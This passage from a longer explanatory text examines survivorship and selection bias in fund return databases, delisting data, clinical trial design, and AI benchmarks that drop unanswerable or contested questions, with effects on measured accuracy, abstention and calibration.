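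A database can list every closed fund and still have survivorship bias if some of their returns are missing. In the 1990s the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), which supplies much of the data for academic finance, released a fund database with "Survivor Bias Free" in its title. Elton, Gruber and Blake (2001), in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database*, compared it with their own records. Every fund was listed, but some had no monthly returns, so analysts who need monthly returns have to leave them out. Of 154 funds with less than $15 million in assets, 51 had no monthly returns, and 50 of those 51 had merged or liquidated. If small funds had the same alphas as large ones, the missing data raised average alpha from −1.13% to −0.77%. This bias of 0.36 percentage points is about 40% as large as the survivorship bias the database was supposed to remove.

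The returns were missing because the Nasdaq exchange, which supplied monthly fund returns to the data vendors, listed only funds with more than $15 million in assets or 1,000 investors. Elton and colleagues therefore suggested that researchers study only funds above $15 million at the start of each period. This is also a filter, but it selects funds by their size before their later returns are known, so it does not favor the ones that will do well. It does narrow the target population, so the results do not cover smaller funds.

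Statistical correction was less successful than finding the missing records. Carhart and colleagues tried Heckman's two-step method on the relation between fund performance and features such as size, and warned that errors in the assumed model could be serious. Their own database had no returns for 53 of the closed funds, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source, so their estimates of the bias are probably somewhat low.

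Adding closed funds back into the data gives a fair average of what investors earned, but that average can still understate managers' skill. A fund with ordinary managers may close after a run of bad luck, so its record ends at a low point, without the better years that might have followed.

### Apparent skill among the survivors

Survivorship can also make fund performance appear to persist. If the best funds of one year tend to be among the best the next year, investors have a reason to believe in skilled managers and to pay for them. Brown and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that such persistence can appear in a sample of surviving funds even when no manager has any skill. In their numerical examples, the effect was strong enough to account for the evidence of persistence that others had reported.

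The effect comes from differences in volatility. In an invented example, two kinds of fund both match the market's return on average. Each year, a steady fund is equally likely to finish 1 point above or below the market, and a volatile fund 10 points above or below. Any fund that falls 10 points behind in a year closes, so every volatile fund still open after two years has beaten the market by 10 points in both. An analyst who sees only the open funds finds the same ones at the top each year and concludes that their managers are talented.

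Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, closely repeated the original simulation. They generated four years of returns for 600 funds of equal skill, with parameters taken from real portfolios, and removed the worst 10% each year, which left 393. When they split the survivors into a better and a worse half, the better half in one year also did better the next. They also sorted the survivors into eight groups, which the original simulation had not done. The false pattern was then J-shaped, because the worst group did better the following year than the groups just above it. Funds at the bottom were mostly volatile, and a volatile fund that survives has a high average return.

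Real funds had no such upturn at the bottom. In earlier data from the same researchers, next-quarter performance rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best, and far more steeply than in the simulation. Hendricks and colleagues concluded that short-term persistence was real. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) later found that persistence was mostly not due to skill. Expenses and common factors in share returns, including the tendency of shares that rose over the past year to keep rising for a while, explained nearly all of it. The main exception was that the worst funds stayed bad. The persistence Carhart measured was not caused by survivor bias, because his data included the closed funds.

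In real fund data, the bias ran the other way. Each year Carhart and colleagues sorted funds into ten groups by past performance and followed each group for the next year. Persistence was weaker among funds that survived to the end of the sample period than among all funds. The simulation used a single-year cutoff, but real funds usually close after several poor years. Closures therefore remove mainly the funds that did badly in both periods, which would have shown persistence. A fund that did badly in the first period and is still open has often recovered since. The 1992 argument was sound for the closing rule it assumed, but closing funds after several poor years reverses the bias.

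### Shares that leave the exchange

Some databases include a failed company but omit its last and worst return. When a company goes bankrupt or no longer meets an exchange's requirements, the exchange delists its shares, and the price afterwards is usually far lower. Shumway (1997), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, found that CRSP's share database lacked correct delisting returns for most stocks delisted for negative reasons since 1962. These delistings generally came as a surprise, so prices had not fallen beforehand to reflect them. Shumway used prices from over-the-counter trading, outside the exchanges, to show that the omitted losses were large.

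Shumway and Warther (1999), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data*, estimated that filling in a return of −55% for missing performance-related delistings would correct the bias in the Nasdaq data. Earlier research had found that small companies' shares earn higher returns than large companies' shares, a pattern called the size effect. After the correction, Shumway and Warther found no evidence that the effect had ever existed on Nasdaq.

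Invented figures show how missing returns could produce a whole finding. Suppose that 5% of small companies and 0.5% of large ones are delisted for poor performance each year, and that each delisted company then loses a further 55% of its value. An analyst who stops counting at the last exchange price overstates the average annual return by 2.75 points for small companies but by less than 0.3 for large ones. This omission inflates the return of small companies relative to large ones by nearly 2.5 points a year.

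Analysts still make the older mistake of testing an investment strategy on today's list of companies. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, estimated that 1,437 stocks had belonged to an index of smaller Indian companies at some point between 2016 and 2025, compared with 252 current members. A portfolio of the current members returned 26.2% a year, while a portfolio of all past and present members returned 21.2%. About a third of the stocks had left because they had grown too large for the index. Leaving those out should lower the current members' average return, so the 5-point gap is net of that effect. The gap is also a rough estimate, because the stock exchange does not publish past membership and Ranse reconstructed it using the value of shares traded as a stand-in for company size. Even the larger portfolio is not one that an investor could have held,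 because buying it in 2016 would have required knowing which stocks would join the index later.

### Language models in finance

Researchers who test language models on financial tasks seldom discuss survivorship bias. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee et al., 2026) reviewed 164 papers from leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Two of them (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias, and 26.8% mentioned look-ahead bias, where a model benefits from information that did not exist at the time of the simulated decision.

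These counts show only how many papers mention a problem. They do not show that the other 162 had biased data, and a paper on summarizing company reports may have little need to discuss delisted shares. But Kong and colleagues describe several ways the bias can arise. Builders often start from companies that are listed today, and when they write questions from later news coverage, they rarely include firms that failed quietly. Models also learn from text that says more about large companies that lasted. Kong and colleagues recommend the remedy that fund researchers adopted, including every company that existed on the date of the simulated decision, whatever became of it later.

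For trading returns, the direction of the error is fairly safe to assume, since companies that fail lose their shareholders' money. It is less certain for question answering. Kong and colleagues note that scores come out too high if models do worse on firms that disappeared, but evaluators need to measure whether they do. Questions about an obscure bankrupt company might be harder for a model because little was written about it, or easier because the signs of trouble were plain. An evaluator can find out by testing the model on both companies that survived and companies that disappeared.

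### Run-in periods before a trial starts

In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients receive a treatment and which receive a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy pill). Because the two groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference in their health is good evidence of the treatment's effect. Filtering patients before random assignment changes whom the result describes but keeps the comparison valid, while filtering them afterward can invalidate it.

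A run-in period is a filter of the first kind. Candidates take pills for some weeks before randomization, and the investigators drop those who do not take them reliably. The Physicians' Health Study, an American trial begun in the 1980s to test whether aspirin prevents heart attacks, put 33,223 willing and eligible male doctors through an 18-week run-in and then randomized 22,071 (66%) of them. The other 11,152 had changed their minds, reported a reason for exclusion or failed to take the pills regularly. Among those randomized, the aspirin group had 44% fewer heart attacks.

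That is a fair estimate of what aspirin did for doctors who take their pills, but a run-in can inflate the estimate for everyone else. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a heart attack in people who take it and does nothing for people who don't, and both groups start with the same risk. If 60% of all patients take it, prescribing it prevents 30% of heart attacks. If a run-in raises that share to 90% among trial participants, the measured reduction is 45%. We don't know how much the aspirin trial's result would have differed without its run-in, because nobody randomized the 11,152 doctors excluded during it.

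The trial's run-in pills contained real aspirin, so doctors who reacted badly to it could also leave before the trial began counting side effects. This kind of run-in can therefore make a drug look more effective and easier to tolerate than it will be in ordinary practice. Investigators still have a good reason to use one, because poor adherence hides real effects and a trial without a run-in needs more participants. The usual safeguard is to report how many people the run-in removed and why, so doctors can judge whether their patients resemble the participants who stayed.

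### Patients who took their placebo

Investigators in a randomized trial have to decide how to handle patients who stop taking their pills. A per-protocol analysis includes only patients who followed the instructions, which seems reasonable because a drug can't help someone who doesn't take it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares all patients by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took their pills.

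The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, gave the best-known demonstration of why this matters. In a 1980 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its investigators compared men who had taken at least 80% of their prescribed pills with men who had taken less. These are the shares who died within five years:

| Group | Took at least 80% of pills | Took less | All men in the group |
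|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15% | 25% | 20.0% |
| Placebo | 15% | 28% | 20.9% |

The clofibrate row shows 10 percentage points fewer deaths among men who took the drug properly than among men who did not, but the placebo row shows that the drug can't be credited with that difference. Men who took their placebo faithfully also died much less often than men who did not, and a dummy pill can hardly have saved them. Faithful pill-takers must have differed in other ways that affected survival, perhaps by being healthier to begin with or by looking after themselves better. The intention-to-treat comparison, which includes everyone, shows a difference of less than 1 point between the drug and the placebo, well within chance.

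Comparing only the patients who took clofibrate faithfully with the whole placebo group would have shown 28% fewer deaths, although the drug had no clear effect on mortality. Comparing faithful takers in both groups gives the right answer here, since 15% died in each, but this is partly luck. If a drug has side effects, the people who keep taking it may differ from those who keep taking a placebo, which would bias the comparison.

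The investigators also adjusted for dozens of characteristics recorded at the start, such as age and signs of heart disease, but the gap in the placebo group shrank only from about 13 percentage points to about 9. Most of what separated patients who took their treatment faithfully from the others was not in the records, which makes this a measured case of data missing not at random. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids the problem by keeping every patient, though it needs an outcome for each one, including those who stopped treatment. It also understates the effect of a drug that works when many patients do not take it.

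### Who may enter, and what the trial is meant to estimate

Eligibility rules filter patients by age, other illnesses or laboratory results, partly to protect them from harm. A heart failure trial published in 1999 found that the drug spironolactone reduced deaths by about 30%. The trial excluded people with poor kidney function or high potassium because the drug can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Serious cases of high potassium were rare in the trial. Doctors then prescribed the drug far more widely. Juurlink and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2004) studied older patients in Ontario who had recently been hospitalized for heart failure and were taking a common type of heart drug. Hospital admissions for high potassium in this group rose from 2.4 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 11.0 per 1,000 in 2001.

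The eligibility rules explain only part of that rise, because doctors in ordinary practice also checked potassium less often than investigators did in the trial. But the rules had excluded many of the patients most likely to be harmed. With that filter, the trial could still show whether the drug works in patients like those enrolled, but its low rate of harm was a misleading guide to how often the drug would injure people in general use.

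People who disagree about such filters often disagree about which question the trial should answer. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted ICH E9(R1), an addendum to its guideline on trial statistics. Under the addendum, investigators should define a trial's estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before choosing how to analyze the data. The definition includes the treatments compared, the population, the outcome, the summary measure, and how the analysis will handle intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping the drug.

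When a patient stops treatment, investigators can count the patient's outcome anyway, which is close to intention-to-treat, count stopping as a failure, or estimate what would have happened had the patient continued. Each option answers a different question, so none is right for every purpose. Under the guideline, investigators must choose before they see the results, so they cannot pick the option that makes the drug look best.

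### How far the comparison with test items goes

The same formula gives the error from leaving out closed funds, patients who didn't take their assigned treatment, or test questions. In the Coronary Drug Project, statistical adjustment left most of the error in place, and reweighting test questions by topic and length may do the same.

The direction and size of survivorship bias in fund returns do not carry over to AI benchmarks. Failed funds close, so the surviving funds look better than the whole industry. Benchmark builders often remove questions that models answer correctly, which lowers scores on the remaining questions. A fund also closes because of its own returns, whereas most filters on test questions are applied before the model under test has answered anything. These filters can bias its score only if the questions that were easy or hard for the annotators or earlier models are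 also easy or hard for it.

The largest difference is that a dropped question can usually still be run. A liquidated fund will never earn another return, and a patient who skipped pills during a five-year trial can't go back and take them. In the earlier example of the company with 1,000 user questions, 360 were dropped because an older model had answered them correctly. Annotators agreed on answers to all 360, so the company can run its current model on them at little cost and measure the gap directly. The 200 questions with no known answer are more like liquidated funds, because the company has nothing to score the model's responses against.

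Evaluations of AI agents, which carry out long tasks step by step, can lose data in a way that is more like a delisting. An agent may run out of time or crash halfway through a task, and an evaluator who discards such runs removes the ones most likely to have ended badly. Running the task again doesn't show how the first attempt would have ended, because the new attempt may go differently. Evaluators could follow the approach of ICH E9(R1) and write a rule beforehand for whether such a run counts as a failure, gets another attempt or falls outside what the evaluation is meant to measure.

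## Keeping only questions that have an answer

The company's first screen removed 200 of its 1,000 user questions because they had no known answer for a grader to compare a response with. An annotator may report "no answer" because the question has none, because it has several, or because the answer is on a page the annotator never saw. A good assistant would respond differently in each case, and dropping the question affects its score differently too.

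### What the label covers

Natural Questions, a Google dataset, pairs real search queries with Wikipedia pages. Annotators mark the passage that answers the query or report that the page has no answer, which they did for about half the training queries. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, re-examined 450 queries on which the annotators had unanimously found no answer, this time searching the whole web:

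| What they found | Share |
|---|---|
| A factual question that the page does not answer | 25% |
| A question that needs a long explanation | 20% |
| A question that needs facts from several passages | 6% |
| An answer on the page that the annotators had missed | 8% |
| An ill-defined question | 38% |
| A question with a false premise | 3% |

The first four rows add up to 59%, and in those cases the problem was mostly with the page, the annotator or the answer format. For example, one query asked when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD, and the date was on another website. Queries with false premises are different because the user needs a correction. A user who asks which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 needs to be told that none did. Many of the ill-defined queries were too vague or subjective to have a single answer.

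The mix depends on the source. In TyDi QA, a similar dataset in other languages, factual questions that the page did not answer made up 50–74% of the sample in each of five languages. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) had legal experts examine questions that a company's policy left unanswered. The experts thought a privacy policy could reasonably be expected to answer 95.7% of the relevant, well-formed ones. The same paper checked 100 unanswerable items from Natural Questions and found that 20 were not questions at all, such as a search for a Mariah Carey tour. Dropping items like these does little harm to a test of question answering.

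Later users of a dataset often filter it further. *ReQA* (2019) reports that only about 36% of Natural Questions examples have a short answer. It kept only those whose short answer is a single stretch of text in an ordinary paragraph, which left about 74,000 training questions from a dataset of over 320,000 examples.

### The queries that MS MARCO discarded

*On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (Gupta and MacAvaney, 2022) studies what happens when annotators fail to find answers that exist. MS MARCO is a Microsoft dataset of search queries, widely used to train and test search systems. For each query, an annotator read about ten passages retrieved by one search system, wrote an answer if they found one, and marked the passages it came from. The ranking test built on this data requires a system to find the marked passages among 8.8 million, so it excludes queries without one. This removed 38%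 of the training queries and 45% of the development queries, which researchers use to compare systems.

Gupta and MacAvaney read 150 of the discarded queries and found that only four were ill-formed. In 20 cases, the annotator had overlooked a passage that fully answered the query. The other 126 labels were correct, because the passages shown gave no answer or only part of one.

They then took 50 of the well-formed, correctly labeled queries and searched the same collection with four other ranking methods. BM25, an old method that matches words, put an answer in its top ten results for 56% of them, and a neural model called monoT5 did so for 68%. Together, the four methods found answers to 35 of the 50 queries, so the collection contained answers to at least that many. The filter also affected some types of query more than others, removing 47% of those that asked for a number but only 28%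 of those that asked for a location.

To estimate the effect on scores, they simulated even stricter filters, keeping only queries with a marked passage among the first k that the annotator saw, and tested the four methods on those queries. The measure is the average reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if its highest-ranked marked passage comes first in the system's results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth. It scores 0 if no marked passage is in the top ten.

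| Passages counted (k) | Queries kept | BM25 | ANCE | ColBERT | monoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.174 | 0.240 | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 33,039 | 0.182 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.350 |
| 10 or more | 55,542 | 0.187 | 0.260 | 0.331 | 0.365 |

Scores rose as the filter kept more queries, and the four systems stayed in the same order. Keeping only queries for which a search engine ranked the answer first lowered every score, although one would expect those queries to be easier. The effect was the opposite with mutual funds, where counting only surviving funds inflated returns.

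Part of the reason may be that one system's results determined which queries were kept, while the scores come from four others. The first system also ranked answers little better than chance, putting a marked passage first for only 15% of the kept queries, compared with the 10% that shuffling ten passages would give. Another possible reason, which the study did not test, is that a query with an answer in first place often has good answers further down that the annotator never marked. A system that ranks one of those first gets no credit. Gupta and MacAvaney ruled out the simplest explanation, that deeper annotation gives each query more marked passages to find, because the trend remained when they kept only one marked passage per query.

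The simulation covers only queries whose answers were among the passages the annotators saw. Extending its trend to the queries MS MARCO actually discarded is a guess, especially for those that none of the four methods could answer. A search that returns ten useless results has failed, and counting such failures could lower the scores again. The stable order is encouraging, but it comes from four systems that were already far apart.

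### Questions with several answers

A question that passes the filter can also have answers beyond the one on record. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) examined NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions in which every question has an answer from Wikipedia. Researchers had treated each question as having a single answer, although annotators agreed on the answer only 49.2% of the time. Min and colleagues had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of the questions. More than half of those in the development and test sets had at least two.

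Often a question's ambiguity appears only after some research. The first Harry Potter film premiered in London on November 4, 2001, and reached cinemas on November 16, so the question of when it "came out" has two good answers. Keeping such questions with a single reference answer makes accuracy look too low, while dropping them means the evaluation no longer tests whether the system can notice ambiguity.

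Min and colleagues instead had systems return a list of answers and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that are listed). A system that gives only the November 16 date has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

For SimpleQA, by contrast, Wei and colleagues required every question to have a single, indisputable answer that would never change. A question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to specify the season. Min and colleagues' data includes an ambiguous question about the same series, which asks in which season Meredith and Derek get married. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, and the person asking may not know that there were two weddings.

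SimpleQA's rule suits a test of whether a model remembers facts, but a high score is weak evidence of how the model handles questions as people usually ask them. The rule also didn't remove all ambiguity. One SimpleQA question was about the year an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was displayed in both 2014 and 2015.

Even research on ambiguity uses this filter. When scoring response quality, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) excludes open-ended questions and queries like "Who won?", to which a system can only respond by asking for more detail. It excludes them because neither kind has a finite set of reference answers.

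### Putting unanswerable questions back

Every question in SQuAD, a reading test that Stanford researchers released in 2016, was guaranteed to have an answer in the accompanying paragraph. A system could do well by picking the words that looked most related to the question, without checking that they answered it. Unanswerable questions came up during the construction of TriviaQA and NewsQA, two other reading datasets of the time, but were thrown out.

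*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. Crowdworkers wrote each one to fit its paragraph and have a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the treaty's name. The best system tested had an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) of 85.8 on the old test. The same design, retrained on the new data, scored 66.3 on the new test, while people scored about 90 on both. In a sample of 100 "unanswerable" questions, seven had an answer. About half the test questions were unanswerable, so at that rate faulty labels could explain only three or four points of the 20-point drop.

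Questions that people write to be unanswerable may not resemble the ones that a filter drops. By January 2021, several models had passed human performance on SQuAD 2.0, which includes such questions. Asai and Choi found that a leading model on SQuAD 2.0 could tell whether a question had an answer 94% of the time, while a leading model on Natural Questions could do so 82.5% of the time.

Models still perform differently on SQuAD 2.0. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), frontier models answered 8.5–11.3% of the unanswerable questions they were given, and open-weight models without special training answered 29–51%. Gemini matched the reference on 283 more answerable questions than Claude but also answered 138 more unanswerable ones. A test that kept only the answerable questions would have shown Gemini's advantage on those but not its additional answers to unanswerable ones.

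*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions drawn from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave the user's intention unclear or omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much medicine to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. The test also includes mathematics and science problems made unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question.

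They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |

The most accurate model, DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.3, was one of the worst at abstaining. If a correct abstention counts as much as a correct answer, Qwen 2.5 overtakes it once about a fifth of the questions are unanswerable. DeepSeek's model was trained to reason at length before answering, and s1.1 is a version of Qwen 2.5 with similar training. That training lowered their abstention recall by 20 and 28 points, respectively. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite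 final answer.

Later models still answer questions when the right answer is missing. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answers to some questions in six benchmarks and measured how often models chose a wrong one instead of declining. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate on every benchmark, but it still ranged from 17% on a reading test to 54% on a medical one. Qwen models answered 90–100% of these questions.

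### What the filter hides about calibration

A definite answer to an unanswerable question is wrong whatever confidence the system states. If a test has no such questions, it can't catch the system being confident about one. Let A be 1 for a question that has an answer and 0 for one that does not. At each confidence level c,

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid C{=}c) = P(A{=}1 \mid C{=}c)\times P(Y{=}1 \mid C{=}c,\,A{=}1)$$

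A calibration curve measured only on the kept questions is higher than the true curve at any confidence level where the system also answers unanswerable questions, because those answers all count as wrong. If a tenth of the answers at 90% confidence are to unanswerable questions, and the system is right on 90% of the rest, its true accuracy at that level is 81%.

Suppose the company's assistant answers the 800 questions that passed the first screen with an average confidence of 80% and gets 80% right. The other 200 really have no answer, but it answers them all with an average confidence of 70%. Over all 1,000 questions, its confidence averages 78% and its accuracy is 64%, so it is overconfident by 14 points. If it instead abstains on 150 of the 200, the gap among the questions it answers is only about 4 points. The filtered test shows no gap in either case.

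How much it distorts measured reliability to remove unanswerable questions depends on whether a model's confidence falls when a question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five small open models, measuring confidence by the probability they gave to the words of their answers. For four of the five, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77–0.84. But it separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54–0.67. The models were about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones they got wrong. On real Reddit questions, confidence was almost no help in identifying the ones with false premises (0.50–0.58). Larger models may do better, and a model's stated confidence may behave differently from these probabilities.

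Models can be overconfident even when every question has an answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across its question sets. If one unanswerable question were added for every ten in a test, and models answered the new questions just as confidently, accuracy would drop to about 72% and the gap would widen from 9 points to about 16.

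The effect can go the other way when a question has an answer but the model cannot know it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right far more often than that. Dropping these questions would remove a case of underconfidence. The formula above does not apply to them, because a guess can be right.

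The filtered curve is still the right one for a product that receives only answerable questions, but few general assistants are in that position.

### How to score a question with no answer

Graders can score unanswerable questions by counting abstention as the correct response, though benchmark builders may say they drop these questions because nobody can score them. SQuAD 2.0 gives 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for any other response. A system that always abstained would score 48.9 on its test set, so the test also needs answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench mixes the two for the same reason.

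*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows what can go wrong without that mix. It gave eight current models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the original questions and about three quarters of the altered ones, so the second figure alone could overstate how well it recognizes that the right answer is missing. Across the eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two. *DeclineCraft* (2026) therefore reports both how often a model correctly abstains and how often it attempts the answerable questions.

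An evaluator who wants a single score can use a rule that Wei and colleagues describe for SimpleQA. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracts p points for a wrong answer. If p is 9, a system scores above zero only if more than 90% of the answers it attempts are right, and it loses 9 points for any definite answer to an unanswerable question. The penalty should reflect how much a false answer would harm the user.

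When scoring calibration, ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better calibrated than they are.

Graders also have to decide what counts as abstaining. If a question asks about a Harry Potter film released in 2008, the best response is that no Harry Potter film came out that year, even though this never says "I don't know". *DeclineCraft* found that such denials made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions when models could not look anything up. Some model families use them much more than others, so counting them as abstentions would change how the models compare. AbstentionBench does count them, using a language model as the judge. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses.

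It is harder to make sure that an "unanswerable" question has no answer. If an answer exists and the annotator missed it, a system that finds it is marked wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a modified version of Natural Questions after seeing that many of its supposedly unanswerable queries had answers. They also left out a set of questions whose answers depend on the date, because those usually have several answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) collected 2,858 candidate questions and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also filters out the borderline cases that are hardest for a model to recognize. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a dataset in languages of West Asia and North Africa, has three annotators per test question. If two of them agree on an answer and the third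 finds none, the third judgment doesn't count in the scoring.

A second search is often the easiest way to check whether a question has an answer. Gupta and MacAvaney concluded that showing annotators a few passages from another search system would have substantially reduced the number of queries MS MARCO discarded. The company could do the same with its 200 questions, then accept several answers where a question is ambiguous and score abstention only on questions that still have no answer.

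## Keeping only items on which annotators agree

The company's second screen dropped 200 questions, such as how long to rest a sprained ankle, because annotators gave different answers. Dropping contested questions raises a system's score if it does worse on them than on others. Evaluators can instead keep these questions and treat the most common answer as the ground truth, but that answer then gets full credit even if two out of five annotators would call it wrong. Many benchmark builders drop questions without a clear majority and use the majority answer for the rest.

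### Clear cases in medical testing

Medical researchers ran into the first problem decades ago. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many tests that looked excellent at first later proved nearly useless. One example was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumors release. In an early study, 35 of 36 patients with colorectal cancer tested positive, but most of them had advanced disease. Later studies included people with small tumors, which the test often missed, and people with other bowel diseases, who often tested positive without having cancer. This error, which researchers call spectrum bias, arises when the patients in a study are easier to tell apart than the patients a doctor will test.

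Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the size of this effect from 218 evaluations of tests. Some studies had compared people known to have a disease with a separate group of people without it, while others had tested the mixed group of patients that doctors see in practice. The diagnostic odds ratio was three times as high in the studies with separate groups. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A test that correctly classifies 80% of both the sick and the healthy has a ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make the test look about 87% accurate in both groups.

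Benchmark builders who keep only questions on which all annotators agree are choosing clear cases, whether or not they mean to. Such questions are a bit like patients with advanced tumors, whose disease is easier to detect.

### Scores at different levels of agreement

OffensEval 2020 was a competition to detect offensive tweets, and most entries had an F1 above 0.90. To find out whether the test was too easy, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had five people label each of 1,173 tweets from its test set. They then rescored 81 of the 85 entries at each level of agreement:

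| Annotators who agreed | Tweets | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 887 | 0.915 |
| 4 of 5 | 173 | 0.817 |
| 3 of 5 | 113 | 0.656 |

The average of these scores, weighted by the number of tweets, is about 0.88, though this only approximates the F1 score on all the tweets. Keeping only the unanimous tweets would therefore have raised the typical score by about 4 points. The effect is modest, even though scores drop steeply down the table, because three quarters of the tweets were unanimous.

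The same filter does more harm where people agree less often. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people compare a model's next turn in a conversation with a professional writer's. All five gave the same rating for only about 25% of the items. A language model used as a judge, giving yes-or-no verdicts, matched the most common human rating 93% of the time when all five people agreed, 80% when three or four agreed, and 75.5% when only two did. Its overall match rate must therefore have been around 80–83%, so a developer who checked it only on unanimous items would overestimate that rate by 10 points or more.

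Expert annotators disagree too. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a skin-disease classifier on cases from Stanford Health Care. A panel of three dermatologists diagnosed each case independently, and the team combined their ranked lists into a reference diagnosis. These are the shares of cases in which the AI system, or the Stanford dermatologist who had originally assessed the case, listed that diagnosis among the top three:

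| Panel's first choices | AI, clinic photos | Dermatologist, clinic photos | AI, patients' photos | Dermatologist, patients' photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% | 72% | 95% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% | 76% | 87% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% | 62% | 73% |

On clinic photos, the system's accuracy was 19 points lower for fully disputed cases than for unanimous ones. On photos that patients took themselves, the system did slightly better when two of the three dermatologists agreed than when all three did. A stricter agreement filter therefore doesn't always raise a score, although the fully disputed cases were the hardest in every column.

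Part of the fall could come from the labels. If three dermatologists name three different diseases, the reference diagnosis is unreliable, and a system may lose credit for a better answer. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) tested models on wildlife photographs from Kenya. Twelve volunteers had classified each image by species, but the study scored its models against an expert's classification. The models were still less accurate on images that the volunteers had disagreed about more. The expert may have made mistakes, but the volunteers' votes did not decide the labels, so much of the fall probably reflects images that are harder to identify. In many of them the animal is far away, badly lit or partly out of the frame.

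An agreement filter also becomes stricter as the number of annotators increases. Suppose that 80% of qualified people would answer a yes-or-no question one way and 20% the other way. Two annotators will agree on it 68% of the time, but five will be unanimous only 33% of the time. A benchmark with two annotators per question therefore keeps many contested questions, while one that requires five to agree drops many that are only mildly contested. A statement that "all annotators agreed" means little unless the builders also report how many there were.

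### Majority votes and stable opinions

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when evaluators keep contested items but replace the votes with a majority label. Its main example was a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which 4–10 annotators judged whether each comment was toxic. The best published system had an AUROC of 0.95 against the majority labels, which made the problem look nearly solved. Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how well a system's decisions would match individual people's opinions.

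They could not score the system against every vote, because annotators sometimes misread a comment or click the wrong button. Their method therefore estimates each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times.

The first step is to estimate how often people depart from their own usual answer. If someone does so with probability f, two of their ratings of the same comment will differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

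$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

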